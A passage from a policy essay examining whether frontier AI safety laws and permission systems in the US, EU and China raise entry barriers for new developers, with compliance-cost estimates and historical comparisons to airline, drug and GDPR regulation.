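In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect on phone apps. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Losing abandoned apps does little harm, but it is hard to tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so halving entry also eliminates some future successes. Having fewer new competitors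 makes it easier for the largest app makers to defend their position, though this doesn't prove that they became more secure.

### Who spends most on compliance

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, tested across the US economy whether small firms bear the heaviest regulatory burden. They used data on jobs held between 2002 and 2014 and descriptions of the tasks in each occupation to estimate the share of wages spent on complying with government rules, which averaged 1.34%.

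The share rose with size until a workplace had about 500 employees, then declined. Relative to their wages, the smallest and largest employers therefore bear a lighter burden than mid-sized ones. Exemptions for small businesses are one likely reason the burden is lighter for the smallest. Companies that have outgrown the exemptions but aren't yet large enough to spread the cost are in the worst position, and they may also be the best placed to challenge the leaders. The study measures only labour, not fees, equipment or the cost of waiting.

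Companies may also avoid growing to a size at which regulation costs them more. Vereckey's MIT Sloan School of Management article *Does regulation hurt innovation?* describes research showing that firms innovate less when hiring more people would bring extra regulation. An exemption for small firms can therefore help them survive while discouraging them from catching up with larger ones.

Across the economy, though, regulation doesn't obviously suppress new business. The economists Nathan Goldschlag and Alexander Tabarrok compared American industries using RegData, a database that measures how heavily federal rules affect each one, and didn't find that regulation had made the economy less dynamic. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, disputes this in *Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?*. It argues that the data need to improve before anyone can draw that conclusion,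 and that regulation tends to help established firms and handicap new ones, though it concedes that federal rules are only part of the explanation. The think tank has a point, because a database covering thousands of rules is poorly suited to detecting the effect of one that blocks entry, such as the certification of cement plants. Still, the null result is a reason not to assume that every additional rule protects incumbents.

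### Licences to compete

American airlines are the extreme case, because Congress told a regulator to control entry. From 1938 to 1978, an airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly scheduled routes between states. The Board could grant one only if "public convenience and necessity" required the service. Airlines already flying in 1938 received certificates under a grandfather clause. A newcomer had to show that the public needed another airline, and incumbents could oppose its application at the hearing.

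Established airlines usually won when new carriers applied to compete with them. In the 1970s a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy found that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had received 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline industry between 1950 and 1974 and had granted none. World Airways, a charter company, applied in 1967 to offer cheap coast-to-coast flights. The Board kept the application for more than six years, then dismissed it because the evidence was out of date.

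Airlines that flew only within California or Texas didn't need a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board, but they did have to meet federal safety rules. Pacific Southwest Airlines and Southwest started this way, and charged much less than the Board's airlines did on routes of similar length. The established carriers attributed the lower fares to those states' good weather and busy routes, which explained only part of the difference. In 1978 Congress began to dismantle the Board's control over routes and fares. New companies such as People Express then entered, even though the Federal Aviation Administration still required safety certification. Many of them soon failed or merged, so open entry didn't guarantee lasting competition.

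The Board issued economic licences, while the aviation agency issues safety licences. A safety licence depends on whether the applicant meets a standard, so the number of airlines and the profits of rivals should not affect the decision. An economic licence depends on who else is in the market. A regulator can refuse a safe fifth airline because it considers four enough, and protecting those four is then part of its job. The interstate trucking licences in Stigler's article were also economic, so his trucking figures are weak evidence about the effects of a safety test.

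In practice, a safety licence can also be used to limit the number of competitors. If nobody has written down what counts as safe, officials have to use their judgement, and they can turn away a newcomer because they think the market is full without admitting it. Stern's finding on published criteria suggests that writing the standard down helps newcomers even when the standard stays as strict. A government might also refuse an AI developer a licence because another competitor would speed up a dangerous race. Its reason would be safety, but the licence would work like the Civil Aeronautics Board's, since the decision would depend on how many developers there already were.

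### Where frontier AI rules fit

These cases differ in whether newcomers pay a cost that existing firms don't, whether they must wait for approval, whether existing firms are exempt, and whether the regulator can turn away a safe applicant. The table compares the cases on these points with the AI laws in California and the European Union and with the licence Altman proposed in 2023.

| Rule | Cost for newcomers only | Wait for approval | Exemption for existing firms | Power to refuse a safe newcomer |
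|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement plants after 1990 | Certification of new plants | Not measured | From certification | No |
| New drugs | None | Longer for later drugs | None | No |
| High-risk devices | None | Longer for pioneers | None | No |
| GDPR | None | None | None | No |
| Airlines, 1938–1978 | Hearings to prove need | Often years | Automatic certificates | Yes |
| California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act | None | None | EU only, until August 2027 | No |
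| Altman's licence | None stated | Yes | None stated | No |

Citing the Civil Aeronautics Board against the two AI laws is a poor comparison, because they share almost nothing with airline regulation. The EU gives general-purpose models that were on sale before August 2025 two more years to comply. This exemption is worth less than a cement company's, because a kiln can run for decades and an AI model soon goes out of date.

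AI still somewhat resembles cement, because a developer has to hire safety staff and set up testing before it can comply, and the leading companies have already paid for much of that. But Ryan assumed flat demand in the model, and demand for AI is growing quickly. Growth makes a market more attractive to enter, so the same rise in entry costs might keep out fewer firms.

The GDPR is the closest match for both laws because it penalises violations without requiring companies to get permission first. If AI follows the same pattern, established developers will benefit largely because customers worried about their own legal risk prefer well-known names. Unlike the GDPR, however, frontier rules exempt most small companies, and customers can't fault a developer for lacking a safety report that the law doesn't require.

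Altman's licence would make developers wait for approval, and the FDA's record is mixed on whom that would hurt. If officials felt less urgency about the fifth capable model than about the first, later developers would wait longer, as they do with drugs. If each leading model raised new questions, the leaders would wait longest and followers would benefit from their work, as happens with devices. In that case, a small company with an unusual design would also face a long delay, with much less money to get through it.

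## Which developers do the AI rules cover, and what does compliance cost them?

American legislators have largely settled on regulating AI models according to how much computation went into training them. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that covers a company once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would use the same figure. Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can work it out before training starts.

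A company's duties then depend on its revenue. One that is above the computing threshold but has little revenue must publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents. One with large revenues must also write, publish and follow a safety plan.

### Where the lines fall

The European Union sets a much lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, and has no revenue test. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". All the heaviest duties then apply at once, although the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

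| Law | Computing line | Money line for the heavier duties | Heavier duties | Highest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million last year | Publish and follow a safety framework, send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
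| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ | As in California | As in California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | 10²⁶ | As in California | As in California, plus fees and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier (proposed) | 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, otherwise $1 million |
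| FRONTIER Act, very large tier (proposed) | 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | As in the large tier |

To meet opponents' concerns, supporters of California's bill raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. Illinois has since required such audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them the most significant difference between that state's law and the other two. The Illinois bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

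New York's RAISE Act originally used a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced this threshold with California's revenue test. The spending test would cover a startup as soon as it used its investors' money to train a very large model, while the revenue test doesn't apply to the startup until it earns enough from customers.

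The FRONTIER Act combines the two tests, and its heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both. The revenue test is easy to meet, since $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year. A company with modest sales and a big training budget could therefore need a yearly audit under the federal bill while California still treated it as small. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as before two House committees.

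A small developer's exposure to fines also depends on the bill. In the amended text from the New York State Senate, the main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a startup that publishes its model report late doesn't face that fine. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the government fine any frontier developer up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A report published 30 days late could in theory lead to a $30 million fine. A court would be unlikely to impose that much for late paperwork, but a startup's lawyers would have to take the possibility seriously.

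### Which companies are in which tier

Developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used to train their models, so sorting them takes some guesswork. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly belong in the top tier of every American text. The laws add together the revenue of companies under common control, so xAI counts with SpaceX, its owner, and Meta's advertising income counts even for a model that Meta gives away. Microsoft and Amazon easily meet the revenue tests, but it is less clear whether either has trained its own model above the computing threshold.

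New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most AI startups fall into this group, so the dispute over entrenchment concerns only the few that want to train very large models themselves.

Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but its 2025 revenue was below the threshold in California's law. That law could cover Mistral if its revenue grows past the threshold and it trains a big enough model.

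A lab can also spend heavily and still count as small. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. A company with no revenue stays out of the higher tiers of all four American texts, even if it trains a model at ten times the computing threshold. This is a problem for safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's sales. The text of SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law. The exemption does help competition, though, because it covers newcomers while they are building on investors' money and have nothing to sell.

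### What keeps newcomers out already

Even without a safety rule, reaching the American computing line is expensive. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, though newer chips do the same work for less. Finishing in 90 days would take some 32,000 H100s running without a break. Figures that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its V3 model in December 2024 support a cost of this order. DeepSeek put the rental cost of training at $5.6 million for roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would be about $170 million at the American line.

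Those sums pay for one successful training run. The developer must also pay for experiments, failed runs and research staff. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that research staff made up 29 to 49% of the cost of the models they examined closely. They found that the cost of training the most demanding models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would rise almost sixfold while a challenger spent two years raising money.

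The cost of talent and data is harder to estimate. Few people have run training on tens of thousands of chips, and their employers can outbid most newcomers for them. The leading developers also collected much of the public web before many publishers began to block their crawlers or charge for access, and they learn from what millions of customers type into their products. A newcomer can buy some data and generate more with existing models, but it can't collect data from its own customers until it has a product.

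A new developer can still overcome these barriers. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, and within two years it had a model that competed with the leaders', but Musk was very rich and could raise billions of dollars quickly. Any protection that a safety rule gives incumbents adds to the existing barriers, so a rule that costs a few million dollars a year will rarely decide whether a company enters the market. It could still matter to a company that has barely raised enough money.

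### Pricing compliance

The best-known published estimates are for a different part of the EU's AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" products such as recruitment software. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average system worth €170,000 comply, and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have it checked. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, replied that a small firm could face costs of up to €400,000. The Commission had an interest in a low estimate because it wanted the law passed, and the think tank had an interest in a high one because it opposed the proposal.

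Most of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality-management system from scratch. Researchers behind the Commission's figures objected that many companies already had one. Both sides could be right about different firms. If so, the difference between their figures is roughly what an established firm saves by already having a system.

Frontier safety duties are very different from those for recruitment software, so a better guess starts from what the laws require. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup that has crossed only the computing threshold must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. One or two employees could probably do this for $500,000 a year. A developer in the large tier needs a framework that covers risk testing, security and incident response. It must also hire an outside auditor every year and send the government regular summaries of the risks from its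 own internal use. Ten specialists at $500,000 each and a $2 million audit would cost $7 million a year. A very large developer must also give a licensed verifier continuing access to its records and staff, and the verifier reports at least every six months. Forty specialists at the same rate and $10 million in outside fees would cost $30 million a year.

| Developer | AI spending per year | Assumed compliance cost | Share |
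|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with one model over the computing line and little revenue | $150 million | $0.5 million | 0.3% |
| Challenger just inside the large tier | $333 million | $7 million | 2.1% |
| Leader just inside the very large tier | $3.3 billion | $30 million | 0.9% |

The compliance costs are assumptions, and the real costs could be several times higher or lower. The spending figures for the challenger and the leader are firmer because they come from the bill, where the large tier starts at $1 billion of spending over three years and the very large tier at $10 billion. Most leaders spend far more than the minimum, so compliance would take an even smaller share of their spending.

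The challenger spends the largest share of its AI spending on compliance, which fits Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic's finding that mid-sized employers carried the heaviest burden across American industry. But that share is only 2%, far below the level that kept a fourth firm out of the market in the earlier example, where a firm that had to spend 100 to enter could afford up to 44 for compliance. Compliance would have to cost the challenger about $33 million a year, nearly five times the assumed amount, to reach even a tenth of its AI spending.

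The leaders' burden is also lighter than the table suggests, because they were already doing much of the work. SB 53 includes a finding that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. Developers can even use a system card, the document of test results they commonly publish with a new model, as the required report. SB 53 therefore adds little to a leader's costs, while a newcomer that crosses the threshold has to build the same system for the first time. California reduces this disadvantage by letting each developer describe its own approach. The FRONTIER Act would be less flexible, because a new Commerce Department official would have to set minimum requirements for every framework, and the more closely those requirements followed the leaders' procedures, the more they would favour the leaders.

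Fees matter less, but their design can favour big companies. New York will charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to fund its new AI office, but the statute doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If ten companies split a $10 million budget equally, each pays $1 million, whether it earns $600 million or $300 billion. If shares were based on revenue, the smaller companies would pay almost nothing.

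Delay would cost a challenger much more than any of this. A developer that spends $333 million a year spends almost $28 million a month, so a three-month wait for permission would cost it twelve times its assumed yearly compliance bill. None of the laws in the table imposes such a wait. The FRONTIER Act does resemble a licence in that it forbids a large developer to build or operate a frontier model before filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill lists no grounds for rejecting it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, however, that the Commerce Secretary could halt work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. A halt that stopped all of the challenger's work would cost it about $41 million. Defying the order could cost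 any frontier developer, whatever its size, up to $10 million per violation per day.

### Are challengers spared or singled out?

Supporters of the federal bill argue that its thresholds protect competition. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaves startups alone. His description fits the bill's financial thresholds. A startup can train its first frontier model without having to give the government much more than a report.

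The FRONTIER Act requires only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue to retain a licensed assessor. Amuse on X, a newsletter that wants a single national AI law but distrusts this one, acknowledges that limit. It still objects that a company of that size can absorb delays and keep a scarce assessor on retainer, while a lab of 12 engineers with a better training run can't. The objection doesn't work for the small lab, which wouldn't have to retain an assessor. It is stronger for a company in the tier below $5 billion, which may have $20 million in yearly sales, $1 billion of investors' money already spent and 90 days after qualifying to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Such a company is also the most likely to displace a leading developer, since a lab of 12 engineers is years from doing so.

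The thresholds place the heaviest relative burden on serious challengers. That burden is about 2% of spending, which is still small next to the cost of chips and staff, and a challenger that can raise $1 billion can usually raise another $7 million. I would take the objection that the rules entrench established developers much more seriously if auditors were so scarce that a newcomer had to wait for one, or if a violation by one inexperienced compliance team could lead to daily fines.

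Overlapping laws could also raise the total cost of compliance. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws reach practically every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply wherever users can access the model. One framework may satisfy several states, since Illinois and New York borrowed much of California's text, but the deadlines differ. A developer has 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The FRONTIER Act would override the state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. This change would help a mid-sized developer with one compliance team more than a leading developer with several.

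The EU's rule is harder to defend on these grounds. Under the same rental assumptions, a model at the EU's threshold costs about $14 million to train. A $7 million compliance programme would add 50% to that, and the rule has no revenue test that would exempt a young company. The code of practice does let smaller companies comply in simpler ways, so a startup shouldn't need the full programme. Fines can also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the €15 million ceiling is 15% of a year's sales, five times the maximum rate for a very large company.

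### Staying below the line

California's law gives developers only a weak reason to keep their revenue just below its $500 million threshold. Suppose crossing it adds $5 million a year in compliance costs, and the developer keeps half of every extra dollar it earns. Another $10 million in revenue would cover those costs, so holding back makes sense only for a company that expects revenue between $500 million and $510 million. Few companies can forecast that precisely, and investors in AI companies want fast growth.

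Developers have a stronger incentive to stay below the EU's computing threshold. They choose the size of a training run in advance, and a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations avoids the systemic-risk duties that apply to one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵, unless the Commission designates the smaller model too. The smaller model would be a little weaker. A developer with no hope of catching the leaders might accept that, but one trying to catch them can't, because the leaders' models are far above the threshold.

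Better training methods can also keep a developer below a computing threshold without making its models less capable. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the computation set by the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of that set by the American one, yet the model's performance came close to that of the leading models of its day. Efficient challengers therefore benefit from a computing threshold, at least until legislators decide that it no longer covers the right models.

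### Developers who give their models away

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anybody can download and run the model. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards with further training. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, block accounts and fix weaknesses it discovers after release.

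None of the five texts exempts open-weight models above its computing threshold. The EU exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risk. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which is above the EU's threshold and below the American one. The American laws define deployment to include letting others copy and modify a model, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. The FRONTIER Act also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that first sold access to a model and later published its weights might have to file a second report.

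Some duties are less expensive for open-weight developers than for others. In both California and New York, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer learns of it, and an open-weight developer will learn of fewer incidents. It also has no reason to guard weights that it has already published. The expensive duties come before release. A closed developer can argue that its filters and monitoring will catch someone trying to build a bomb, but an open-weight developer has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, so it must test what the model can do without them. If the results are alarming, it has to withhold the weights, because it can't publish them and still limit access to trusted customers. Publishing them may have been its main way of winning users from the leading developers.

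Revenue tests reduce the burden on independent labs that give their models away, because these labs often earn little from them. The tests don't help Meta, whose revenue from other businesses immediately puts it in the top tier.

Whether the rules cover startups that adapt open models depends on the drafting. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used enough computing power to cross the threshold, so a startup that spends $1 million fine-tuning a free model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations isn't covered. The FRONTIER Act doesn't repeat that wording, and it counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so it is less certain whether the startup would be exempt. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the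 original. Congress could adopt a similarly clear rule at no cost, which would save small companies legal fees.

An open-weight developer also can't avoid a state's law by withdrawing from the state. New York's law covers frontier models that operate even partly in the state. A closed developer could block customers there, but anyone in New York can run a downloaded model. In practice, the state can collect fines far more easily from an American developer than from a Chinese one with no assets in the United States. A strict rule could therefore discourage American companies from publishing their weights while American users kept downloading Chinese models. The closed American leaders would then lose their domestic open-weight rivals but still compete with the Chinese ones.

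## What have permission systems for AI done where they already exist?

No government yet requires developers to get the kind of licence Altman proposed in 2023 before they train a frontier model. But China reviews chatbots before companies may offer them to the public, American officials held back models from two leading developers in the summer of 2026, and the United States requires licences for many exports of advanced AI chips. None of these systems has a comparison group as good as the one Rogers had for medical devices, so the evidence gives clues about their effect on entry but doesn't measure it.

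### China's register

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before it offers the public in mainland China a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots, but not training a model, using one privately or selling one only abroad. Although the Chinese term means "filing", a company can't lawfully open such a service until the regulator accepts the filing, so for a chatbot maker it works much like a licence.

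In China, a developer files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the service itself with the regulator's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Preparing to file is a fixed compliance cost. Under a technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, the developer must write at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination, and at least 90% of a random sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

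Approvals have nevertheless come faster each year. The Cyberspace Administration of China had approved 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. The total reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the regulator's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). The regulator approved an average of about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026.

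China's first chatbot approvals, at the end of August 2023, went to the startups Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan as well as to large companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. Baichuan was less than five months old. Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, had to wait about two more weeks. Moonshot, founded in March 2023, opened its Kimi chatbot to everyone that November. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek among the services approved by the end of March 2025. Some of these startups were well connected, however. Baichuan's founder had built the search engine Sogou, and Zhipu grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University. A company without such connections might have waited longer.

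There is little sign that registration seriously held back DeepSeek or Moonshot. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so China's best developers were catching up while registration was required. But they could train models and publish the weights without approval, so their progress is weak evidence of what a licence to train would do.

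The best figure on waiting times comes from Beijing, which had 216 approved models by February 2026, more than anywhere else in China. City officials said that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials were describing their own performance, and their average probably leaves out companies' preparation time and abandoned applications. The figure also comes after more than two years of practice. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to everyone until more than five months later, although the rules weren't yet in force for most of that time.

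Companies already on the register may rarely have to wait again. The regulator's latest notice lists 133 new services in two months but only one change to an existing entry, even though developers update their models often. If approved services can usually switch to a better model without a new filing, the wait mainly affects newcomers.

Startups in China can avoid most of the paperwork by building on an established developer's approved model. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells services to firms entering the Chinese market, explains that an app that directly uses an approved model only has to register. A company that fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy needs the full filing, even if the model is open-weight and free to download. Registered apps more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, from 435 to 955, while fully approved services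 rose by two-thirds. The growth in registered apps helps the companies that sell access to approved models, although many startups would buy access anyway because it is easier.

China's register shows that a permission system can coexist with rapid market entry, but not how many serious competitors there are. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the total of 1,245 registered services is not a count of models or companies. The register also leaves out those who failed, withdrew or never applied. Chinese regulators had acted against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Some of these products may have skipped registration and others may have carried banned content, so the figure doesn't measure how many developers the filing rule kept out.

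A comparison with the United States wouldn't show whether the filing rule discouraged new companies either. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, which leaves more customers for local startups. That protection could have attracted more new companies than the rule discouraged.

### The American reviews of 2026

The US government gained influence over model releases without passing a licensing law. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already had voluntary agreements with major developers. According to the law firm DWT (2026), these let it test models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

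The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a broader voluntary framework. Officials would measure models' cyber abilities with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which officials would help choose. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

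The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. But it leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic had just launched both models, so this was a halt after release rather than a review before it. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the ban covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

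On 26 June, the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models too, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

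OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something closer to a review before release. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the new models, including the most powerful, Sol, to a small group of partners from 26 June. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The Commerce Department approved the public launch after CAISI had run more tests (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*). OpenAI released the models to the public in July, less than five weeks after the limited release. It was complying with a request rather than a published legal order, and Altman described cooperation as the most effective path to a wider release, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release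 after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026).

Both episodes drew complaints about secrecy. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) objected that the government never explained the controls, but *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that it did give a reason, which was that Amazon had found what officials said was a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether Fable was more dangerous than those models or whether officials treated Anthropic more harshly. Altman had a different complaint about GPT-5.6. He accepted extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration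 begins tomorrow*).

The White House's voluntary AI testing framework was supposed to make things clearer, but it hasn't. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, but didn't disclose its text, tests or starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing and asked who had access to the document.

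The reviewers are also short of staff and money. The US testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had no permanent director in November and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) adds that most people who can test frontier models work in the private sector, and that developers decide what access to give evaluators for each release. A bill introduced in November would make reviews mandatory but let a developer proceed if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

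These episodes hurt two leading developers in the short run, while rivals could keep selling their models. Neither involved a startup, so they provide no direct evidence about new companies entering the market. But an 18-day halt would cost the challenger in the earlier compliance example about $16 million, and a newcomer might have no older models to sell in the meantime.

Secret criteria favour companies that already deal with the government. Altman said OpenAI was helping to shape the framework, and Anthropic has promised to work on standards. A newcomer may not know what the tests measure until it submits a model. Stern's findings on medical devices suggest that publishing the criteria would shorten reviews. Some of the cyber tests have to stay classified because attackers could learn from them, but that reason doesn't apply to the deadlines or the rules for choosing customers, which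 are also secret. A developer that thinks officials have treated it unfairly can't rely on the executive order in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

The order could also cover companies that the state laws mostly don't, because its threshold depends on a model's cyber abilities rather than its developer's revenue or computing power. An efficient startup could therefore need a review before it had any customers.

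### Licences for chips

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule on the "diffusion" of AI that would have extended its licence requirement for chip exports to most of the world. The rule gave the freest access to the United States and 18 close allies and kept the tightest limits on China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. Nearly every other country got a quota, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027.

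Large American cloud companies could avoid those quotas. A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to become a "universal validated end user". Once approved, it could build data centres in the quota countries without a licence for each shipment, and its chips didn't count towards the quotas. In return, it had to meet security requirements and keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. It could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group, and an American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

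A cloud company based in India or Brazil couldn't get this status. It could apply for a national version, which needed a separate approval for each country and had its own limit, or it could seek part of the national quota. Any company could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, far too few for a frontier training run.

Small American cloud companies could also apply for the universal status, but the percentage limits made it worth much less to them. A provider with a million chips could put 70,000 of them in Brazil, while one with 20,000 could put only 1,400 there, fewer than the rule let any buyer import in a year without a licence. The small provider would have had to meet the same kind of security requirements for almost no benefit.

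The rule would have protected cloud companies more directly than AI developers. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon, the largest American cloud providers, also build AI models or own stakes in companies that do. A startup in a quota country might have had to rent its computing power from a competitor.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, so nobody can measure its effect on entry. The rule's text shows who would have had easier terms, but not how many companies would have applied, how quickly officials would have approved them, or whether the quotas would have been tight enough to matter.

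Washington continued to license large chip exports case by case. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Humain had launched only six months earlier, so being new didn't prevent it from getting permission. But it belonged to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and was backed by a government negotiating directly with Washington, advantages that few startups could match.

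## Do the leading developers want these rules, and what does that show?

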